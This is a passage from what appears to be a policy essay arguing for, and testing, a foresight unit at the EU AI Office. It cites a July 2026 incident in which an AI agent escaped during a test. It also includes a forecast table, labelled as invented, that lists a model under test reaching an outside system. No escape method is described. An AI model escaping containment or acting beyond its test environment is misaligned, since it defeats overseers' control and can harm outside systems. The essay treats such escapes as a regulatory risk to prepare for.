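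These warnings did not predict the July breach. Pistillo writes mainly about companies that put unreleased models to work, and an agent that escapes during a test is a somewhat different case. In May, two months before the breach, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) warned in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act's drafters hadn't had agents in mind. The five problems they discuss are performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. Someone would have had to combine the technical and legal warnings to see how an escaped model might fall outside the rules, which is a good task for a foresight unit.

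It isn't clear why the EU left the question open. The exemption sensibly spares researchers from needing a regulator's approval for each experiment. The Commission may also have thought that its broad reading made an amendment unnecessary. The Omnibus of July 2026 could have clarified the law, but it mainly aimed to simplify and postpone obligations, and lawmakers had nearly finished it when the breach became public. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) still described the Act's reach as uncertain.

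Without a new law, the Commission could have published its interpretation in early 2026, asked developers how they isolate dangerous tests, and agreed with them on whom to call after an escape. A court might still reject the interpretation, but developers would have known before July what the regulator expected. Benifei told AFP that the Act had correctly anticipated agents going rogue, and that his concern was enforcement. In this case, then, the EU had foreseen the risk but had not made the practical preparations.

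### Arguments against a foresight unit

One objection is that the staff would do more good as evaluators. With a two-person foresight unit, the Office would complete one or two fewer full evaluations a year, and no study shows that the unit's forecasts would be more useful than those evaluations. Benifei already considers the Office's staffing far too low for the risks. A regulator with only four or five evaluators should probably let one of them spend a day a week on foresight instead of creating a unit.

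The objection is weaker for an office with 36 to 40 safety staff. According to The New Indian Express, it took months for the EU to test Mythos after the US imposed export controls, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. More evaluators don't help if they have no model to test, and two more wouldn't have settled how the testing exemption works. Someone who had prepared for a loss of access might have arranged a joint test with AISI or a standing agreement with the developer.

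Others object that managers will ignore the unit. The OTA's closure and the 27-month wait in Britain support this objection, and the warnings about internal models suggest that publishing a good paper isn't enough. But the British government accepted most of the Regulatory Horizons Council's recommendations on medical devices, which went to a named department that had to reply. A unit that only circulates reports is unlikely to be worth two posts, so the AI Office should create a foresight unit only if a manager must answer each finding by a fixed date.

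A more cynical worry is that managers will read the forecasts but use them to justify what they have already decided. The council's charter requires it to prioritise products with high potential benefit, so its advice will tend to suit a government that wants growth. Von der Leyen made her prediction about human reasoning in a budget speech, where rapid progress is a good argument for more money.

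Organisations can also discourage unwelcome forecasts without anyone ordering it. In 2011 the International Monetary Fund's own evaluation office examined why the Fund, which monitors the world economy, had given so few clear warnings before the 2008 financial crisis. Among other causes, it blamed groupthink and a widespread belief that large, rich countries were unlikely to have such a crisis. Some staff had feared the consequences of contradicting the countries they were assessing. The AI Office could have similar trouble with forecasts that upset a large developer or a member state. Recording probabilities before a decision makes them harder to adjust afterwards, but it doesn't help if staff are afraid to write down what they think.

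Finally, critics can argue that adaptable rules are more useful than predictions. The 2021 omission supports this view, because lawmakers fixed it during ordinary negotiations. The Act also lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law, which should be more reliable than guessing in 2024 what the right threshold would be in 2028.

But adaptable rules work only if somebody notices when they need changing and has a replacement ready. The threshold has not changed since 2024, even though the Commission's outside experts recommended raising it. Lawmakers also make rules adaptable only where they expect change. The Commission can amend the threshold by itself, but changing the testing exemption requires the agreement of Parliament and the member states. Early warning is most valuable for the parts of the law that lawmakers have not made easy to change, and the July breach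 exposed a problem in one of them.

### How a regulator could test its own unit

The AI Office could learn more about foresight from three years of its own records than from the existing research. A foresight unit would write down each forecast with a probability, a deadline and an exact rule for deciding whether it came true. It would also record what a simple method predicts, such as continuing last year's trend, because a unit whose forecasts are no more accurate than that adds little. The table shows the scoring for five invented forecasts.

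| Event within six months | Unit's forecast | Simple method | Did it happen? | Unit's Brier score | Simple method's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer notifies the Office of a model above 10^27 FLOP | 60% | 40% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Developers notify at least 20 new models | 80% | 70% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| The best model reaches the cyber trigger | 70% | 50% | No | 0.49 | 0.25 |
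| The scientific panel sends a qualified alert | 30% | 50% | No | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| A model under test reaches an outside system | 50% | 20% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.21** | **0.32** |

The unit does better on average, but five questions are weak evidence of skill. If its true advantage were 0.05 and scores varied between questions as much as they do here, it would take nearly 90 independent questions to tell skill from luck with reasonable confidence, or more than two years at ten questions a quarter. It would take longer with related questions, because a single surprise can decide several at once. For managers who dislike Brier scores, the Forecasting Research Institute has converted them to a scale on which always guessing even odds scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%, as Good Judgment explains.

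Managers could test whether the forecasts affect decisions by writing down their plans before and after reading the foresight unit's paper. Suppose the head of the safety unit plans to hire two lawyers, reads the forecast on cyber capabilities, and then hires one lawyer and one cyber specialist. That would count as a changed decision. It wouldn't count if he had already planned to hire the specialist, even if he praised the paper. Keeping this record takes a few minutes per decision and gives much better evidence than asking him a year later whether the foresight unit was useful.

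A changed decision isn't necessarily better, so once a year two or three members of the scientific panel could review a sample of the changes and judge whether the original plan would have worked as well. Before learning the outcome, the reviewers should see what managers knew when they made the decision, because a sensible precaution can look wasteful if nothing goes wrong.

The Office should also list the events that surprised it each year and check whether the unit, or anyone outside, had warned of them. It should record false alarms in the same list, because a unit could avoid missing any problem by warning about everything, which would waste a lot of time. If after three years the unit hasn't beaten the simple method and managers have changed only one or two minor decisions because of it, the Office should move the staff to evaluations.
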